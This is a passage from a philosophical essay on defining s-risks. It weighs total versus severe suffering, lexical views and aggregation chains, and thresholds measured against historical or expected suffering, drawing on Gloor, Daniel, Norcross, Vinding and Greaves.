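One reply to the objection is that the s-risk is the event that creates the 10^25 unhappy beings in the example, not the nearly perfect future as a whole. Preventing that event would leave the 10^35 happy beings as they were, and people of almost any moral view would favour doing so. MichaelA (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, similarly uses "suffering catastrophe" for what happens and "s-risk" for the chance of it. Lukas Gloor commented under that post in 2022 that calling a utopia with occasional headaches an s-risk can suggest that the entire future should be prevented. He said that nobody had intended this, but that the complaints were one reason the Center on Long-Term Risk changed its definition.

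If the suffering has its own cause, this reply works against the claim that nearly perfect futures count. In the headache case, the suffering may not have one. If headaches are an unavoidable part of having a head, the founding of the civilisation brings them about, and preventing every headache would mean preventing the paradise too. The same difficulty arises with the many Earths and with Omelas, the city in Ursula Le Guin's story where everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child. Althaus and Gloor compare some of the better futures to Omelas. Anyone whose definition uses "involve" instead of "bring about" also cannot make this reply.

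### Whether existential risk is any better

Another participant in the thread called Shulman's criticism fair but found the definition of existential risk just as frustrating. Shulman had written that all existential risks are roughly similar in importance. On a suffering-focused view, and on many others, this is false, because a permanent dystopia is much worse than extinction. The two are similarly bad only if one considers the loss of future happiness as bad as the suffering, or accepts certain moral rules that are not obvious either.

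This seems right as a criticism of the concept of existential risk, and Althaus and Gloor made the same complaint. But the reply doesn't refute any step of the argument about headaches. It shows that the definition Shulman treats as a model is also flawed, which is, if anything, a reason to use narrower terms for both kinds of risk.

The two faults also differ in kind. People can apply Bostrom's definition to their own views because potential depends on values. MichaelA notes that on a sufficiently suffering-focused view, anything short of the near-complete eradication of suffering might be an existential catastrophe. The headache future has nearly eradicated suffering, so it presumably wouldn't be an existential catastrophe even on that view. The absolute definition still counts it as an s-risk, whatever anyone's values.

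### Replacing the headaches with torture

Another reply is that nobody who worries about s-risks was thinking of headaches. A participant in the thread suggested that a fairer example would be Shulman's hell with billions of times more happy people added. They noted that some people who work on s-risks hold lexical views, on which certain kinds of suffering are worse than any number of lesser pains, but conceded that without such a view there might be no good way to tell the cases apart. Several of the 2017 definitions specify "severe" suffering, which would exclude headaches.

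This defeats the example but only part of the argument. Suppose that each year one person in 100 billion suffers four hours of torture instead of a headache. The total suffering is again 4.6 × 10^24 person-years, but now all of it is severe. This future is much less obviously a utopia, and some people would refuse to call it one, so the change weakens the claim that the definition covers futures everyone would welcome.

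It does not make the case important again to the history of suffering. Shulman replied that the definition fits even worse on a lexical view, because people who hold such a view would in practice ignore these scenarios and focus on ones where one person in a hundred or a thousand is tortured. If one in a thousand of the 10^30 people were being tortured at any time, the total would be 10^36 person-years of torture, about 200 billion times as much as in the rare-torture future.

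Some small shares are much larger than that, however. In the discussion of the research agenda, another reader considered a civilisation that spends 0.01% of its resources (one part in 10,000) on programs that suffer, such as simulations of nature or very realistic video games. The reader suggested that such suffering could be unusually easy to prevent, because a small group that cares strongly about it might win over a society that only weakly wants the programs. This advantage could plausibly make up for a factor of 10,000, especially if far worse futures are also far less likely, but not for a factor of 200 billion. How much Shulman's objection matters in practice therefore depends on how close to perfect the future is.

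### Happiness that goes to someone else

Knutsson would include mixed futures because he finds it especially hard to justify exposing people to great harm for a "pure benefit", meaning one that does not reduce anything bad. In his example, a driver would be justified in driving somewhat less carefully, and so slightly endangering pedestrians, to get an injured person to hospital in time to prevent chronic pain, but not to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson argues that filling space with happy lives resembles the second case. It would expose future beings to extreme suffering without their consent, and the benefits would go to others. He doubts that positive value exists, but says his analysis does not simply follow from that doubt.

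On this reasoning, the 10^35 happy beings do not compensate the 10^25 unhappy ones, and neither would any larger number. One can reach a similar conclusion without appealing to the ethics of risk. Almost everyone would call a future with 10^25 wretched beings and nobody else an s-risk, if anything is one. Adding 10^35 happy beings in distant galaxies would change nothing for the wretched beings, so it would be strange if a term meant to be about suffering no longer applied.

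This argument is a good answer to the requirement that people broadly agree that an s-risk makes the future bad. It hardly applies to the headaches, since Knutsson has horrible lives and severe suffering in mind. It also does not meet Shulman's other standard, because 10^25 wretched lives are still few compared with a future that has 10^35 wretched lives, however many happy beings are added. If it is wrong to risk someone's extreme suffering for other people's pleasure, it is wrong whether there is one victim or 10^25, so the argument gives no reason to set the threshold at the amount of suffering Earth has had so far.

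## Total suffering, severe suffering or the share of lives

A threshold for "suffering on an enormous scale" could apply to at least three quantities: total suffering, total severe suffering, or suffering per individual. The table below applies each measure to four futures from the discussion of nearly perfect civilisations. One unit is a year of torture, and a year of headache counts as a thousandth of a unit. In the second future, everyone lives for a century and the unhappy beings are in agony throughout.

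| Future | Total suffering | Severe suffering only | Suffering per year lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 people in torment for a billion years | 10^39 | 10^39 | 1 |
| 10^25 beings in agony among 10^35 happy ones | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^-10 |
| 10^30 people for a billion years, with one headache a year per 100 billion people | 5 × 10^21 | 0 | 5 × 10^-18 |
| All 8 billion people now alive in torment for a century | 8 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^11 | 1 |

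The headaches are about six billion times worse than the century of torment in total suffering, but they rank last if only severe suffering counts. The century of torment on Earth and the billion years of torment in space are equally bad per year lived, even though the billion years contain 10^27 times as much suffering.

### The grid of scope and severity

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes the size of a risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Scope can be personal, local or global, where "global" means all of humankind and its successors. Intensity can be endurable, if people can recover or find ways to cope, or terminal, if they die or permanently lose most of their chance of the life they aspire to. For example, a life sentence in prison is personal and terminal, and a genocide is local and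 terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

This grid had no column for anything worse than "terminal". Bostrom added a "hellish" column in 2013 but, as Sotala and Gloor note, put no concrete outcomes in it. Sotala and Gloor filled it with "extended torture followed by death" for one person and a "global hellscape" for everyone. They cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients as evidence that people consider some fates worse than death. Most respondents said this of incontinence, dependence on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed. Some people in such conditions also choose euthanasia where the law allows it.

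In his talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel extended the grid in both scope and severity. Human extinction would affect all future human generations and remove everything of value. He said s-risks go further, because they threaten sentient life throughout the universe and bring about things that are bad in themselves. He introduced them as having "the largest possible scope and the largest possible severity".

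Taken literally, that would exclude nearly everything. Daniel counted a universe one quarter full of suffering as an s-risk, but its scope is not the largest possible. His real example of something worse than a fatal car crash was the life of a chicken in a battery cage, which is surely not the worst possible life. He presumably meant that s-risks lie towards the high end of both scope and severity.

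Even on this looser reading, the grid differs from a total because it sets separate minimums for scope and severity. In a total, scope can make up for a lack of severity, so a thousand times as many people with a thousandth of the pain each give the same sum. The headaches are cosmic in scope but endurable, so they are nowhere near the corner. Mixed futures are harder to place, because the grid assigns one severity to each outcome, as if it affected everyone alike. If only the 10^25 beings in agony count as affected, their future belongs in the far corner, however many happy beings live alongside them.

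### Definitions with and without "severe"

Three of the wordings compared earlier require severe suffering: Daniel's, Sotala and Gloor's, and the one in Baumann's 2022 book. The 2016 and 2019 wordings do not, and neither do pages that adopted one of them. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017) now gives the relative wording, and the EA Forum's *S-risk* entry has only "suffering on an astronomical scale".

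The difference is smaller in practice because most people who write about s-risks have severe suffering in mind, including those who quote a definition without the word "severe", as DiGiovanni does.

Definitions that use the word "severe" apply it to only one side of the comparison. Daniel's definition compares severe suffering in the future with all suffering on Earth so far, however minor. If a hundredth of past suffering was severe, counting only severe suffering on both sides would make the threshold a hundred times lower. Probably nobody intended this mismatch, and a factor of 100 is small compared with the uncertainty about insects.

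DiGiovanni limits his article to involuntary suffering because fewer people dispute that all of it is bad, but he does not make "involuntary" part of the definition. Marathon runners and hunger strikers suffer by choice. Someone who thinks that a runner's pain is part of what makes the race worthwhile would object to the premise that all suffering is bad, but could accept that all involuntary suffering is bad. DiGiovanni adds that the arguments for prioritising s-risks work equally well with or without voluntary suffering. The restriction also excludes very little, because the victims in the usual scenarios, such as wild animals and simulated minds, have not chosen to suffer.

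### Adding up small harms

When Baumann posted his FAQ on a forum, one commenter gave a more extreme version of the comparison between a near-perfect paradise and a small hell. The commenter thought this version probably came from Carl Shulman. In one world, 7 billion people suffer horrendous torture. In the other, TREE(4) people (a finite number far too large to write out) enjoy lifelong bliss, except that each of them suffers a single pinprick. Anyone who counts only total suffering must judge the second world worse, which the commenter thought crazy. The judgment seems odd partly because it gives no weight to the bliss, and partly because it adds up pinpricks until they outweigh torture, when many people think that no number of pinpricks is as bad as billions of people being tortured.

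A much smaller number would be enough. If the torture lasts 80 years, the 7 billion victims endure about 1.8 × 10^19 seconds of it. If a pinprick lasts one second and is a millionth as bad as a second of torture, 1.8 × 10^25 pinpricks are as bad as all of that torture. At 10^25 minds per star, the people living around two stars would be enough if each had one pinprick.

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, argues that people should accept this kind of addition. In his example, a vast number of people have minor headaches that will last another hour unless someone kills an innocent person. A consequentialist, who judges acts by the value of the resulting world, has to ask whether enough headaches could be worse than one death. Many people say that no number could. Norcross answers with a chain:

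1. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death.
2. Some larger number of slightly lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down to broken ankles.
3. Some number of mild ankle sprains is worse than those broken ankles.
4. Some number of mild headaches is worse than those sprains.
5. If "worse than" is transitive (whenever A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), some number of headaches is worse than one death.

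One way to avoid the conclusion is to reject a step, for instance by saying that death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes. Norcross asks whether anyone can seriously believe that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. The other way is to reject transitivity. He imagines a runaway trolley whose driver must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver chooses, another option is better.

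Norcross also points out that higher speed limits save many people a little time and cause a few deaths, and that it is reasonable to think this trade is sometimes worth making. Someone who accepts the trade already weighs small benefits against deaths.

He says that people who believe in moral rules against killing can agree that the headaches are worse and still refuse to kill the innocent person. But a definition of s-risks only has to measure outcomes, so such rules can't justify leaving pinpricks out of the total.

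### What a severity requirement changes

Counting only severe suffering excludes headaches and pinpricks, but it still includes the earlier case of rare torture, and the share of people in agony can be even smaller than in that case. The earlier threshold of 1,000 times all past human suffering is 3.5 × 10^15 person-years. Even if a year of agony counts as no worse than an average year of past human life, 3.5 × 10^13 people who each spend a century in agony would reach that threshold. In a future of 10^35 lives, that is about one life in 3 × 10^21.

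The requirement also excludes futures with vast amounts of suffering just below the threshold for severity. Suppose 10^30 people spend their whole lives in pain, hunger and fear that fall slightly short of severe. This future does not qualify because it contains no severe suffering, although its total suffering far exceeds anything in the Earth's history. Few people who worry about s-risks would be happy to leave it out. Lowering the threshold would include it, but a low enough threshold would also count the headaches again.

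### Where severe suffering begins

Possible thresholds for severe suffering are far apart. According to *Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022), Justin Klocksiem draws the line between "discomfort" and "genuine pain", which presumably puts a broken ankle on the severe side. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) discusses a much higher threshold, at suffering so intense that the sufferer is unable to consent to it. Many broken ankles would fall short of that. Sotala and Gloor's "hellish" column suggests a third threshold, at fates worse than death, but the conditions in the hospital survey need not involve much pain.

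Vinding adds that the line cannot be set at a fixed temperature or voltage, because being burned for some time by a rod at 100 degrees can be far worse than touching something at 200 degrees for a split second. A fixed intensity of pain may not work either, since people may be able to bear a constant pain for a while and then find it unbearable.

Wherever the line is, a series of cases can cross it in tiny steps. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, starts with one person in scalding water at 200 degrees. It is surely worse for a hundred people to be in water at 199.99 degrees, and worse still for ten thousand to be in water at 199.98 degrees. After enough steps, a vast number of people are in water that is only mildly uncomfortable, and by transitivity this is worse than the single scalding. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that at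 some point a drop of a hundredth of a degree matters more than a hundredfold increase in the number of victims.

A similar argument applies to duration. A ten-minute agony could be replaced with 100,000 agonies of the same intensity, each one second shorter, and the step repeated until each agony lasts only a second. A critic who gives long agonies special status must also accept that, at some point, an agony loses that status by being one second shorter.

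Vinding objects that such chains conflate a stimulus with the experience it causes. In one version, someone burns at 500 degrees for a day, then at 490 degrees for ten days, and so on down to 50 degrees for 10^45 days. A moment at 50 degrees may be only uncomfortable, but a person who has to stay at that temperature will soon be in agony, so the last case is not mild. This objection works against chains in which one victim suffers for a long time, but not against chains in which more and more victims each suffer briefly, or chains that describe the experiences themselves.

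The chain may also require more people than any future could contain. If the water is only mildly uncomfortable 90 degrees lower, there are 9,000 steps, and multiplying the victims by 100 at each step leads to 10^18,000 people. The largest future considered earlier, with ten million settled galaxies, would have 10^43. But a hundredfold increase is very generous for a hundredth of a degree. If 1% more victims were enough at each step, the chain would need about 10^39 people, who would fit in that future. The argument from small steps shows at most that some number of mild discomforts is worse than the scalding. Whether the future has room for that many depends on the increase needed at each step, for which nobody has a good estimate.

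### Lexical views

On a lexical view, some amount of one bad thing is worse than any amount of another. Many people find it plausible that a day of extreme suffering is worse than any number of mild headaches. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) describes the alternative that many find hard to believe, which is that some population in which everyone has a life almost worth living is worse than ten billion people living long lives of unrelieved agony.

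A chain of small steps looks like a refutation of such views, because if there is a radical difference between the two ends, there should be a radical difference at one of the steps. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Millian Superiorities*, show that this does not follow. Vinding (2020), in *Lexical views without abrupt breaks*, applies their result to suffering. Suppose that three seconds of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one second is not. Line up a stubbed toe, one second of torment, two seconds and three seconds:

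- Enough stubbed toes are worse than one second of torment.
- Three separate seconds are worse than two.
- Two lots of two seconds are worse than three.

Enough of each item can therefore outweigh the next one in the chain. But outweighing three seconds of torment takes two lots of two seconds, which is four seconds in total, and no number of stubbed toes can match four seconds of torment. So no number of stubbed toes can outweigh the last item in the chain.

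This has a drawback, which follows from an argument in Mogensen's paper. Suppose one tortured life is no worse than some number k of lives that are barely not worth living. If adding the same people to both sides of a comparison never changes the result, then two tortured lives are no worse than 2k of the milder ones, three are no worse than 3k, and so on. So if some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of milder ones, a single tortured life must be too. A threshold of three seconds, or three lives, is possible only if adding the same people to both sides can change the result. The value of what happens here could then depend on how much torment there is in regions that nobody can affect. On this kind of dependence, Mogensen quotes Derek Parfit's remark that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

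Vinding's 2022 essay lists other ways to hold a lexical view. Klocksiem accepts an abrupt line between discomfort and genuine pain. Vinding compares crossing it to a small step in a new direction, because genuine pain can start out slight and still be bad in a way that discomfort is not. Another option is for each further discomfort to add less badness than the last. If the first counts for 1, the second for a half, the third for a quarter and so on, the total never exceeds 2. Bentham's Bulldog asks why a speck of dust in one person's eye should matter less because people in distant galaxies have specks in theirs. This is the Egyptology objection again, and it seems serious. Vinding suggests that the badness might diminish only when discomforts are compared with more intense suffering, while they still add up normally among themselves.

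Vinding prefers views on which being lexically worse is a matter of degree. *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory* (Knutsson, 2021) develops this approach. In a simple version, a chain runs from unbearable suffering to mild discomfort in a hundred steps. The claim that each state is lexically worse than the next is true only to degree 0.01, but the degrees add up to 1 over the whole chain, so no single step is decisive. Bentham's Bulldog treats lexical badness as infinite badness on the scale for milder pains, and replies that it cannot be vague whether something is infinitely bad. Vinding would reject that view of lexical badness because it assumes that all pains can be placed on one numerical scale.

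Risk is harder for lexical views to handle. Bentham's Bulldog, following the philosopher Michael Huemer, compares sparing everyone on Earth a stubbed toe with a tiny chance, 1 in N, of sparing one person torture. Preventing the stubbed toes seems clearly better. Now suppose N galaxies each face this choice, and what happens in one does not affect the choice in another. If preventing the stubbed toes is better in each galaxy, it should be better to do so in all of them. But this would prevent a vast number of stubbed toes instead of, on average, one case of torture. To avoid this conclusion, someone with a lexical view can say that even the smallest chance of preventing torture matters more than any number of stubbed toes. Minor pains would then hardly ever influence a decision, because almost any action slightly changes the risk of something terrible.

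Bentham's Bulldog also distrusts the intuition behind lexical views because people are bad at imagining large numbers. For example, they will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as 200,000. A commenter replied that agony is a different state of the nervous system from mild pain, with different nerve fibres and brain regions, and that a trillion radio waves cannot displace an electron as a single gamma ray can. This shows that mild pains in different people do not combine into agony for anyone, which nobody disputes. Enough radio waves do carry more energy than one gamma ray, so even in physics the comparison depends on what one wants to measure.

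A definition of s-risks can require severe suffering without taking sides in this dispute, just as a hospital can keep separate statistics for major burns without claiming that one major burn is worse than any number of minor ones. Someone who thinks that headaches add up without limit can still use "s-risk" only for agony and find another term for the rest. The restriction needs only a reason to treat severe suffering as a separate category, and the effects of such suffering on people are a reason whether or not it has lexical priority.

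### Dividing by the population

Another reader of Baumann's FAQ proposed measuring suffering per head. The reader argued that total suffering grows with the population even when nobody's life gets worse, whereas the average gives a better idea of how severe the suffering is. The reader acknowledged that an average can hide a small group in a terrible state.

The commenter who raised the pinpricks pointed out a worse case. Suppose a thousand people suffer torture at intensity 10, and someone adds another thousand who suffer it at intensity 9. The average falls from 10 to 9.5, so by this measure the world has improved. Few people could accept that conclusion when the only change is that twice as many people suffer torture.

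The commenter thought that prioritarianism, the view that helping someone matters more the worse off they are, might better express the idea that greater suffering matters more. This view needs no cutoff, but the weight given to suffering would have to rise very steeply with its severity. For the headaches in the table to matter less than the century of torment, an hour of headache would have to matter less than one six-trillionth as much as an hour of torture, and a larger civilisation would require an even smaller fraction.

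One can also count lives instead of averaging intensities. Sotala and Gloor define a "net suffering outcome" as one in which more people have predominantly unhappy lives than predominantly happy ones. Each life counts as +1 or -1, so a mildly unhappy life weighs as much as a lifetime of torture.

Measuring the share of lives in severe suffering avoids the problem with the additional torture victims, because the share stays at 100% when they are added. But if the added victims suffer just below the threshold for "severe", the share falls to half. Adding happy people also lowers the share, without helping anyone in agony. The share also depends on who counts as part of the population. If each of 10^19 land arthropods counts as an individual, torturing every human on Earth would affect fewer than one individual in a billion.

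The share of lives also doesn't measure how many beings suffer, since it is the same in both of the table's futures of universal torment. It could therefore only be a second requirement alongside a minimum total. Requiring both would exclude the headaches and the 10^25 beings in agony among 10^35 happy ones. But it would face the earlier objection that creating happy people in other galaxies should not stop a future from being an s-risk.

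## Measuring against the suffering we expect

The Center on Long-Term Risk defines "cosmically significant amounts" of suffering relative to the suffering one expects the future to contain (X), rather than the historical total H. Unlike H, X changes whenever the forecast does.

The wording is usually dated to 2019, but it may be slightly newer, so "2019 or 2020" is safer. The Center's page gives August 2019 as the date of its last edit, yet it uses the name Center on Long-Term Risk, which the organisation adopted only in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. Someone must have edited the page after the stated date, if only to change the name. The comment that announced the new definition begins "We at CLR", so it is probably from March 2020 or later too.

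### Why the definition changed

Gloor later gave two reasons for the change. One was the complaint about the headaches, that the old label seemed to condemn a whole utopia. The other was that the label covered risks that no one prioritized in practice, not even people who care mainly about suffering. If such cases are called "s-risks", people may conclude that s-risks in general are unimportant.

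The label caused trouble in the 2018 discussion of the Effective Altruism Foundation's new fund. The fund's mission statement equated s-risks with "worst-case risks". The reader who thought that 10^25 unhappy beings among 10^35 happy ones would be an amazing outcome asked whether the fund regarded human extinction as comparatively benign. One of the fund's managers answered that some of the managers personally held such a view, but that it would not affect their decisions. They wanted to avoid actions that were slightly good on some plausible moral views and very bad on others. The foundation then changed the mission to reducing "the worst s-risks".

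The relative definition excludes the headaches as long as something much worse is possible, since even a one in a billion chance of universal torment adds far more to X than the headaches do. But if someone were certain that the headache paradise was coming, their X would consist entirely of headaches, so the headaches would be significant relative to it. This is less absurd than it sounds, because they would have no worse suffering to prevent.

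### What the event has to exceed

The Center doesn't specify how to compare an event with X. A reader of the announcement distinguished three possibilities, which are easier to follow with symbols. Let S be the suffering that an event would cause, p the probability of the event, and B the suffering that one expects from all other causes. Then:

X = pS + B

The definition could require any of the following:

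- The event raises expected suffering well above X. If the event occurs, the expectation goes from X to S + B, which is a rise of (1 − p)S.
- The difference between the event's occurring and its not occurring, which is S, is large relative to X.
- S is large relative to B.

The reader tested these on an event that is almost certain to happen and would cause a tremendous amount of suffering. Intuitively, the risk of such an event is an s-risk. Suppose the event would cause 1,000,000 units of suffering and we expect 1,000 units from other causes. The table shows the result at the reader's probability of 99.9999999% and at two lower probabilities.

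| Probability of the event | X | Rise ÷ X | S ÷ X | S ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,000 | About 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 501,000 | About 1 | About 2 | 1,000 |
| 99.9999999% | About 1,001,000 | One billionth | About 1 | 1,000 |

If the definition refers to the rise in expected suffering when an event occurs, the near-certain event does not qualify. X already includes almost all the suffering the event would cause, so expected suffering rises by only a thousandth of a unit when it happens. The other two comparisons avoid this problem because they compare a future with the event to a future without it.

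S ÷ X still can't exceed 1/p, however much suffering the event would cause, because X includes pS. The ratio is at most 2 for an event with a probability of 50%, and at most about 1 for an event that is almost certain. If "significant" meant ten times X, no event with a probability above 10% could be an s-risk. Anyone who compares S with X therefore has to choose a cutoff below 1.

Greaves (2023) faces a similar choice in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that destroys a large fraction of the future's expected value, and suggests 90% or 50% as possible fractions. If half is enough for an s-risk, comparing S with X rather than with B changes the threshold by at most a factor of two. An improbable event has to cause about half as much suffering as we expect from all other causes either way. A near-certain event has to cause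 about as much suffering as we expect from all other causes if we compare S with X, and half as much if we compare it with B.

Greaves's own formula resembles the comparison that fails for the near-certain event. It measures how far an event lowers expected value from its present level, which already reflects the chance of the event. She accepts that a nearly certain event will then not qualify, because it is close to being the status quo. This is harder to accept for s-risks, because people who were almost sure that a galaxy would fill with suffering would want a term that covered it, especially if they still had a small chance of preventing it.

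She also discusses what she calls the "problem of old catastrophes". Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over the world in 2010 and everyone has known this since. By 2023, the takeover is part of the evidence. Assuming it occurred no longer changes anyone's expectations, so it seems not to be an existential catastrophe. One solution is to use the probabilities from before the takeover happened or became inevitable. This would also work for an s-risk that has only recently become near-certain, but not for one that people had expected all along.

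Gloor's explanation of the definition is closest to the comparison with B, since he asks whether the suffering is significant compared with "other sources" of expected suffering. He also requires the suffering to be astronomical in scope, for instance more than has existed on Earth so far. The Center does not state this requirement, though its word "cosmically" may imply it. The requirement keeps the old threshold as a minimum. Without it, anyone who expected very little suffering would have to count small harms as s-risks. For example, if X were a hundred years of agony, one person in agony for a century would be enough.

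DiGiovanni quotes the Center's definition, but his summary describes s-risks as involving suffering that is significant relative to "the scale of the long-term future as a whole". This could be a much higher threshold. If we expect 10^35 beings to exist and 10^25 of them to be unhappy, another 10^25 unhappy beings would double the expected suffering but make up only one in ten billion of all beings. DiGiovanni was probably summarising the definition rather than changing it, but the two phrases are equivalent only if suffering makes up a substantial part of the expected future.

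### Whether likelihood is part of the definition

An event can cause far more suffering than X or B and still be extremely improbable. If B is 1,000 units, an event that would cause a million units is 1,000 times B, whether its probability is one in a thousand or one in 10^30. Nobody should devote much effort to preventing the event if its probability is one in 10^30. These comparisons therefore do not solve the problem Gloor raises in the second reason, that the label covers risks that are no one's practical priority.

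Gloor had written that, under the new definition, people who focus on suffering and the long-term future would always prioritise s-risks if they could do enough about them. A reader replied that the risks also have to be likely enough. Someone could think that s-risks are preventable but so improbable that it is better to help animals now, particularly if they dislike gambling on small chances. The reader thought this view was probably very wrong, but wanted to check that the definition didn't imply anything about likelihood.

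Gloor agreed that this was probably the best way to think of it, but added that the definition arguably accounts for probability implicitly, because comparing each source of suffering with all the others requires multiplying its probability by its magnitude and severity. This amounts to a fourth comparison, between pS and X, which gives the event's share of all expected suffering. In the table's example, the share is 50% if the event has a probability of 0.1%, 99.9% if it is almost certain, and practically zero if its probability is one in 10^30.

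Measuring an event's share of expected suffering comes closest to what Gloor wanted the new definition to do. If an event accounts for half of all expected suffering, preventing it would halve the total, so anyone who wants to reduce expected suffering has a strong reason to try. But this measure makes it harder to agree on which events are s-risks, because people would first have to agree on how likely each event is.

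In a talk published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel said that s-risks are by definition the worst risks in scope and severity, but not necessarily in probability, in how easy they are to prevent, or in how much others neglect them. If s-risks had no chance of happening, there would be no sense in trying to reduce them. Under his definition, two people can agree that an event would be an s-risk but disagree about its probability.

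The fund manager's 2018 proposal used likelihood differently. It would have limited the term to the few per cent of scenarios that account for most of the expected suffering. This assumes that future suffering has a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few unlikely futures contain so much suffering that they account for most of the average. If one likely future accounted for most of the expected suffering, no small group of scenarios would fit the description. The near-certain event would again not qualify, because it occurs in almost every scenario.

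Gloor conceded that the definition is not rigorous enough to withstand much scrutiny, but he thought it useful as a "pointer". This seems right for the cases he and his colleagues had in mind. A one-in-a-thousand event that would cause vastly more suffering than everything else combined can pass all four comparisons. The results differ mainly for events that are almost certain or almost impossible.

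### How a new forecast can create an s-risk

The reader who distinguished the three comparisons noticed that an event can become an s-risk, or stop being one, because of news about something else. Suppose that only two events could cause suffering:

- E1 has a probability of 0.5 and would cause 10 units.
- E2 has a probability of 0.001 and would cause 1,000,000 units.

X is 0.5 × 10 + 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,005 units. E1 would cause only about 1% of that, so it is insignificant. Now suppose that new evidence lowers the probability of E2 to one in a million. X falls to 5 + 1 = 6 units, and the 10 units from E1 are more than the whole of X. E1 now qualifies, although it is no more likely than before and would cause no more suffering. (The units can be as large as one likes, so both events could exceed H.)

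| | E1 before | E1 after | E2 before | E2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise ÷ X | 0.005 | 0.83 | 994 | About 167,000 |
| S ÷ X | 0.01 | 1.7 | 995 | About 167,000 |
| S ÷ B | 0.01 | 10 | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Share of X | 0.5% | 83% | 99.5% | 17% |

E1 becomes more significant on every measure, but the results for E2 depend on the measure. Its share of X falls from 99.5% to 17%, as one might expect when it becomes a thousand times less likely. But S ÷ X rises from 995 to about 167,000, because X shrinks while S stays the same. If people worked to prevent E2 and nearly succeeded, E2 would therefore be more significant as measured by S ÷ X than when they started.

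The reader expected some people to find it unintuitive that E1's status depends on beliefs about an independent event, but thought the reaction would depend on their perspective. For someone deciding what to work on, it is reasonable for E1's status to depend on how likely E2 is. A disease that kills no more people than before can become a country's leading cause of death because doctors have learned to treat another disease. Similarly, once E2 is very unlikely, E1 accounts for most of the suffering that anyone can still expect to prevent.

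It is more of a fault in a term that people use to describe the world. If one author calls E1 an s-risk and another denies it a few years later, a reader will naturally assume that they disagree about E1, when they may disagree only about E2. The probabilities of events in the distant future are also so uncertain that an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and an error that large about E2 is enough to change whether E1 counts as an s-risk.

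X can also be very different from the amount of suffering in any likely future. In the example, X is 1,005 units before the new evidence, but there is a 99.9% chance that the future will contain either 10 units or none. E1 is the only possible source of suffering in those cases, yet it counts as insignificant because of the remaining 0.1%. This partly fits DiGiovanni's view that we should concentrate on the worst outcomes because some futures could be far worse than typical ones. But a relative threshold can therefore exclude most of the suffering that is likely to occur.

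### Whose forecast to use

Gloor thought people could reasonably disagree widely about how much suffering to expect, and wanted them to discuss this separately from the definition. They can, but until they agree on X, they may not agree on which events are s-risks. Like the optimist and the pessimist in the earlier example, they can disagree about whether an event is an s-risk even if they agree on what it would do.

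Surprisingly, optimists will also count more events as s-risks than pessimists will. Suppose two people both expect 10^35 units of happiness. One expects a million times as much happiness as suffering, a ratio that Althaus and Gloor considered much too high. The other expects a hundred times as much. X is then 10^29 for the optimist and 10^33 for the pessimist. An event that would cause 10^30 units of suffering is ten times the optimist's X but a thousandth of the pessimist's.

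In their essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argue that people tend to expect too little suffering, partly because they underestimate the chance that at least one of many improbable things will happen. For example, if there were 50 independent ways for the future to go badly wrong, each with a 2% probability, the chance of at least one would be about 64%. A reader who accepts their argument will raise X, and should then call fewer events s-risks.

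A shared forecast would prevent these disagreements. Greaves discusses several kinds of probability that could provide such a forecast for existential catastrophes, and each has a counterpart for s-risks.

The simplest option is to use each person's actual degree of belief. Greaves points out that a bad day, or even a tingle in the little finger, might make someone much more pessimistic about humanity's future, and that this should not make the bad day an existential catastrophe. With a relative threshold for s-risks, such a day would also raise X, so some events would stop being s-risks until the person became less pessimistic.

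One could instead use evidential probabilities, which reflect how strongly the available evidence supports each possibility, regardless of what anyone believes. A bad mood doesn't change a person's evidence, so it doesn't change X. People with different evidence can still have different values of X. Greaves accepts this and mentions that one could also use the evidence available to humanity as a whole.

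Some philosophers think that the same evidence can support more than one set of probabilities. Greaves notes that, if so, the claim that an event is an existential catastrophe may be true on some reasonable probabilities and false on others. This could happen often with s-risks. If the evidence supports any probability for E2 from one in a million to one in a thousand, X can be anything from 6 to 1,005, and whether E1 qualifies has no definite answer.

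Another option is to use objective chances, like the chance that a coin will land heads. Greaves thinks that these can't be the chances of fundamental physics. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has a probability of 1 at all times, and X would be the suffering that will occur. But there may also be chances at a higher level of description. President Kennedy put the chance of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and this could have been a good description of the political situation even in a deterministic world. It is hard to decide which level to use, which is partly why Greaves tentatively prefers evidential probabilities.

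### Before or after the fact

Greaves also distinguishes between judging an event by what it actually causes and judging it by what one could expect of it beforehand. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world. It has a 1% chance of lasting for a billion years and causing 10^15 units of suffering. Otherwise it soon collapses and causes almost none. The expected suffering from the takeover is therefore 10^13 units. If X is 10^14, the expected suffering is a tenth of X, but the actual suffering will be either ten times X or close to zero.

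The Center's definition mixes these approaches. "Events that bring about" suffering seems to refer to what an event actually causes, but the benchmark is the suffering we expect. On this reading, no one can know at the time of the takeover whether it is the kind of event the definition describes, only that there is a 1% chance that it is. Greaves doesn't think this rules out a definition based on actual effects, because people can still estimate and reduce the probability that an event will turn out to be a catastrophe.

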